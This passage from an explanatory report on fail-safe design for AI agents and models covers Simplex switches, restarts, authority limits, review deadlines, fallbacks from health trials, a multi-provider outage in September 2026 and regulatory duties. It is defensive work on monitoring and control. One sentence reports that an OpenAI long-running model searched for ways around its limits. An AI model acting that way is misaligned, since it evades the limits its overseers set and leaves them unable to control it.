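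The calculation is only as accurate as its physical model. If a heavy load halves the cart's braking power, the safe distance at ten checks a second grows from 1.42 to 2.63 metres, so the survey recommends updating the operating limits whenever the load or tool changes. The switch also depends on accurate sensor data. A switch that relied on the Cruise car's mistaken interpretation of the collision would have allowed the car to pull over. Adding sensors helps less than expected if they all share a clock, a processor or a power supply.

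### Code and email

An agent that writes emails has no equivalent of the braking formula, because no physical law predicts how a customer will react to a message. Once the agent has sent the message, no controller can recall it. A simple, trusted program also can't write a decent reply to a complaint.

The switch also needs a precise rule to check. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that instructions for agents, such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately", are incomplete and depend on context. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give an example of this problem in robots. A robot told to wash a cup may perform every movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so somebody has to define separately how to recognise a clean one.

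Sha applied the idea to pure software, using the example of sorting a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list first, and then a slow program that engineers have verified goes over the result. If the list is already in order, the slow program finishes quickly. If not, it sorts the list itself. A small verified module prevents the fast program from changing or deleting entries. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, but checking whether an email is tactful isn't much easier than writing a tactful one.

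Programming is an intermediate case. Automatic tests can check part of what new code does, and the simple controller can be a rule that keeps the old version running. The system stays in the recovery region as long as the old version still works. If the agent's update deletes a column of customer addresses, restoring the old version won't bring them back, so the system has to switch to the simple controller before the deletion.

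For email, the designer can create a recovery region by holding messages in an outbox for ten minutes. A simple program can then block a message to 4,000 recipients or one with the customer database attached. It would still let through a polite email that contains false information.

### Other elements and the failures they address

Most AI systems will need additional protection, because Simplex covers only what a switch can check in time.

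| Element | Failure it addresses | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical checks that stop output | Overflow and NaN | Values that are wrong but finite |
| Restarts from a clean context | An agent misled by its own earlier text | Bad notes that survive the restart |
| Limited authority | Harmful actions from any cause | Many small actions within the limits |
| Reversible actions | Late detection | Harm that happens at once |
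| A deadline for human answers, with a default | Reviewers who answer too late | A default that does harm in large numbers |
| Reserve reviewers | A sudden rise in requests | A rise larger than the reserve |
| A rehearsed fallback | Loss of the main system | A cause that also disables the fallback |

Numerical checks are the easiest to justify. Output computed from NaN is already worthless, so stopping it does almost no harm, and the check rarely raises a false alarm.

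Regular restarts can be worthwhile even when nobody has noticed a problem. One agent in the two-state model has a 0.2 percent chance of derailing at each step and never recovers on its own. If the operator restarts it every 100 steps, it is coherent for about 90 percent of steps, however long the job lasts. Restarting every 10 steps raises this to about 99 percent.

Each restart also discards useful context, so the agent needs a summary of its progress. If the agent writes the summary itself, it can carry a false belief past the restart. The furniture shop could instead have a separate program build the summary from the order book and the bank's records. Activation capping, which limits drift along one direction of a model's activations, might make restarts less urgent, but only for the kind of drift it targets.

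Limits on authority put a ceiling on the loss:

largest loss = limit per day × days until somebody notices

If the agent's limit is $2,000 a day and the shop finds mistakes only in its monthly accounts, the loss could reach $60,000. Checking the accounts weekly reduces this to $14,000 without changing the agent. Short-lived access credentials also help by limiting how long an error can continue. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that a robot should lose any ability that depends on a remote service when the connection fails, but keep local functions such as balance and braking. Such limits are more reliable against a confused agent than against one that searches for ways around them, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

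When an agent asks a person for permission, the design should specify how long the agent waits and what it does by default if nobody answers. If the team of 20 reviewers can clear 20 requests a minute but 60 arrive, 200 requests are waiting after five minutes, and a new one would take ten minutes to reach a reviewer. If each request has a ten-minute deadline, later requests then start to expire, and in a long surge about two-thirds of them get the default.

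The default action then matters more than the reviewers. Delaying a few hundred refunds is harmless, but stopping in place is harmless only for one car, not for several hundred. Designers should therefore assume that every request might get the default at the same moment. Reserve reviewers reduce how many requests do. A company can train staff who have other jobs and call them in when the queue reaches a set length.

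### Fallbacks that people have used

A fallback can be simple if all the options are harmless. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial called Oralytics, in which an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send people a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. Poor docking or a lost connection sometimes kept the toothbrushes from delivering their data. When the algorithm lacked the data it needed, the system chose at random among the available options, with equal probability. The messages were no longer tailored to the person, but the trial continued and its records stayed complete.

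Oralytics could use a random choice as its fallback because an extra or missing message does little harm, but that would be a bad fallback for refunds or drug doses.

The same team had more trouble with MiWaves, a trial meant to help young adults use less cannabis. They ran the algorithm and the rest of the service on one machine without separating them. Both competed for memory and eventually crashed. If the fallback had been a third program on that machine, it would probably have crashed too. Ghosh and colleagues recommend reserving resources for each component.

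The third case comes from HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged walking. Step counts sometimes arrived late, and the algorithm used estimates until they did. The real counts then overwrote the estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. After a failure, an operator investigating an unstable agent would need a record of the exact input the agent had, including any values that later turned out to be wrong.

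People make good fallbacks only if they are available and have recent practice at the work. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". For example, a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions is fairly safe while its call centre can still take over the whole load. But managers may see that the call centre is quiet and cut its staff, leaving the firm with a written plan that no longer works.

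### Three providers fail on one morning

Many companies plan to switch to a rival's model if their main one fails. This plan had an unplanned test on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three services failing together was unusual.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Company's explanation |
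|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | First fix at 8:17, further errors until 9:15 or 9:55 | A routing error, for the first period |
| Gemini | 7:45 | 8:15 | Google confirmed no general outage |

The times for Gemini come from users' experiences described in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor. ChatGPT recovered at 9:15 according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, but at 9:55 according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Errors were frequent during these periods, but some users could still get through.

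How well a backup worked depended on which one a company chose. A company that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have had a working backup for 80 minutes, then trouble with both for at least 34 minutes. A company that switched to Grok would have had trouble with both Claude and Grok for nearly all of Claude's outage.

Claude and Grok may have shared a dependency. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. According to Engadget, Anthropic hadn't said whether its own problems were related. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that all three companies' outages had the same cause.

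A calculation shows how misleading it would be to assume that providers fail independently. Suppose each of three providers is down for 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, all three would be down together for

0.005³ × 8,760 hours ≈ 4 seconds a year

At that rate, 34 minutes of joint trouble would take about 500 years to accumulate. The 0.5 percent is invented, and one morning of trouble doesn't prove a common cause. But providers can fail together even without a shared data centre, for example because all of them are busiest during American working hours.

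Falling back to another service may also have spread the disruption. ITPro mentions speculation that people who couldn't use Grok or Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Gemini's dip coincided almost exactly with ChatGPT's first outage, which fits the same explanation, but it could also mean that frustrated users were quick to report small problems. OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention extra traffic.

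The idea is plausible because if three equal providers each run at 70 percent of capacity and one fails, the other two would each have to run at 105 percent to serve everybody. Amazon's shipping-speed fallback had the same weakness.

Cursor, a programming tool, uses several companies' models but was still disrupted. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor attributed this to the problems at Grok and Claude. It isn't clear whether Cursor tried to redirect its users' requests.

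A backup that shares fewer dependencies with the main system might be a small model on the company's own computers, a set of fixed rules, or people. Each would do less, so the company would have to decide beforehand which tasks come first.

An outage is easier to handle than instability because everyone can see that the service is down. An unstable model may keep answering, so someone has to decide to switch to a backup. If the backup is a rival model and the operator sends it the whole conversation, it receives the same strange input along with the first model's confused replies. The backup should start from verified records instead.

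### Cheap responses first

Most alarms about rare instability are false, so an operator can't stop the system at every one. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, H the harm that a stop prevents when the alarm is real, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping pays on average only if

p·H > C

If one alarm in a thousand is real, H has to be more than 1,000 times C. Few ordinary tasks meet this condition, but a cheaper response may still be worthwhile, even if it prevents only part of the harm. Its average gain per alarm is

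gain = p·s·H − c

where s is the share of the harm it prevents and c is its cost. In the following invented example, an unstable run of the furniture shop's agent would cost $10,000. The three values of p are roughly those of the single detector, the pair of detectors and the widespread disturbance in the earlier example of a million runs a day.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Gain if 0.1% of alarms are real | Gain if 9% are | Gain if 75% are |
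|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent's payments for an hour | $0.50 | 80% | **$7.50** | $720 | $6,000 |
| Have a person review the run | $10 | 95% | −$0.50 | **$845** | $7,115 |
| Stop the agent for the day | $200 | 99% | −$190 | $691 | **$7,225** |

The best response (in bold) becomes more drastic as the evidence gets stronger. When only 0.1 percent of the alarms are real, holding the payments is the only worthwhile response. It also gives a second detector time to examine the run, and the result can raise p enough to justify a human review. When three-quarters of the alarms are real, the operator should stop the agents. By then there may also be too many alarms for people to review.

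The ranking changes if the possible harm is very large. If $10 million is at stake and the costs and percentages stay the same, stopping is the best of the three responses even when only one alarm in a thousand is real. An operator using the single detector would then stop about 10,000 runs a day. An operator who can't accept that needs either a better detector or a less dangerous job for the agent.

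The less disruptive responses must be in place before an alarm sounds. The shop can hold payments only if its payment system has a way to do so. Hodge and colleagues recommend that, before deploying a system, developers define the immediate action for each type of alert and how to assess its effects. They also stress that evidence of safety applies only within the conditions the designers specified, so an alarm that the system has left those conditions is a reason to reduce its authority, even if it has not yet done anything wrong.

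Returning to normal operation needs its own rule. If the agent regains full authority as soon as an alarm stops, it may switch between full and reduced authority for hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats recovery as separate from protection, and requires that the conditions for the task hold again and that somebody with authority over the system permit it to resume. One way to do this would be to reduce the agent's authority in steps automatically and require human approval for each step back up.

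The survey also proposes a measure that penalises designs for being too cautious as well as too bold:

safe-success rate = runs that complete the task without an unacceptable violation / all runs

An agent that refuses every task scores 0, however harmless it is. But a design with 940 safe successes and 10 unsafe runs in 1,000 scores higher than one with 900 safe successes and 2 unsafe runs, although many operators would prefer the second. The survey therefore recommends reporting the number and severity of violations alongside the rate.

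### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a fail-safe design by law. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but it doesn't define that state, so the provider of a balancing robot or a trading agent has to work out what it should be.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore comply without a fallback if it had another convincing way to make the system robust. For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. An agent that misreads its own notes has a similar problem, but it is doubtful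 whether this rule covers it, because the agent's weights don't change.

None of these duties applies yet. Shelby describes a provisional agreement from May 2026 to postpone them, which has since become law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The furniture shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

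The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses novel inputs more directly. It recommends that developers demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't specify a test for failing safely.

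Financial regulation assumes that systems will fail. British banks and insurers must identify their important services, set the longest disruption they could tolerate for each, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby points out that an AI model can pass this test while giving worse and worse answers, because the service never goes down. He proposes that firms also decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

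A firm could test its model every hour with 200 questions whose answers are known. Suppose the model normally gets 2 percent wrong, and the firm switches to its fallback after 10 or more errors in one round. If the error rate rises to 8 percent, a single round has about a 96 percent chance of detecting it. At the normal error rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.7 percent per round, or roughly one every six days.

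Hourly tests of this kind might have helped find some of Anthropic's 2025 faults sooner, if the test questions had passed through the affected servers. They are much less useful for novel inputs, because 200 familiar questions can't show how the model will respond to an unfamiliar one. Shelby also acknowledges that correctness is hard to monitor when a firm rents its model from a provider that may change it without notice.

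### How far practice follows

Many elements of a fail-safe design are already in use. Waymo pauses its service before storms, OpenAI restores earlier versions of its models, and banks have long put suspicious payments on hold. There is little published evidence that operators combine these elements into a complete design for a large AI model.

Shelby cites a November 2024 survey by British financial authorities, which found that about three-quarters of firms already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. He argues that the staff who assess a model's fairness and accuracy rarely share records with those who plan for disruptions. A firm may have assessed a model thoroughly before approving it, but never asked how the firm would operate without the model. This is a practitioner's judgement, and his framework is untested because the three cases he applies it to are invented.

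Research has a similar gap. Of the 262 papers Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern how agents behave, and only 14 deal with whether evidence about an agent remains valid over time. These counts measure the amount of research on each subject, not its quality. But an operator who wants to know whether last year's safety tests still apply to an agent that has since accumulated a year of notes will find little guidance.

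The rules on disruption already apply to British financial firms, so they can't wait for the AI Act. The regulator has said that these rules cover AI like any other technology. A firm can't write a test for an input that nobody has imagined, but it can rehearse the consequences. It can withdraw the model without warning on a busy working day, with the usual replacement unavailable, and measure how long staff take to restore the most important services.
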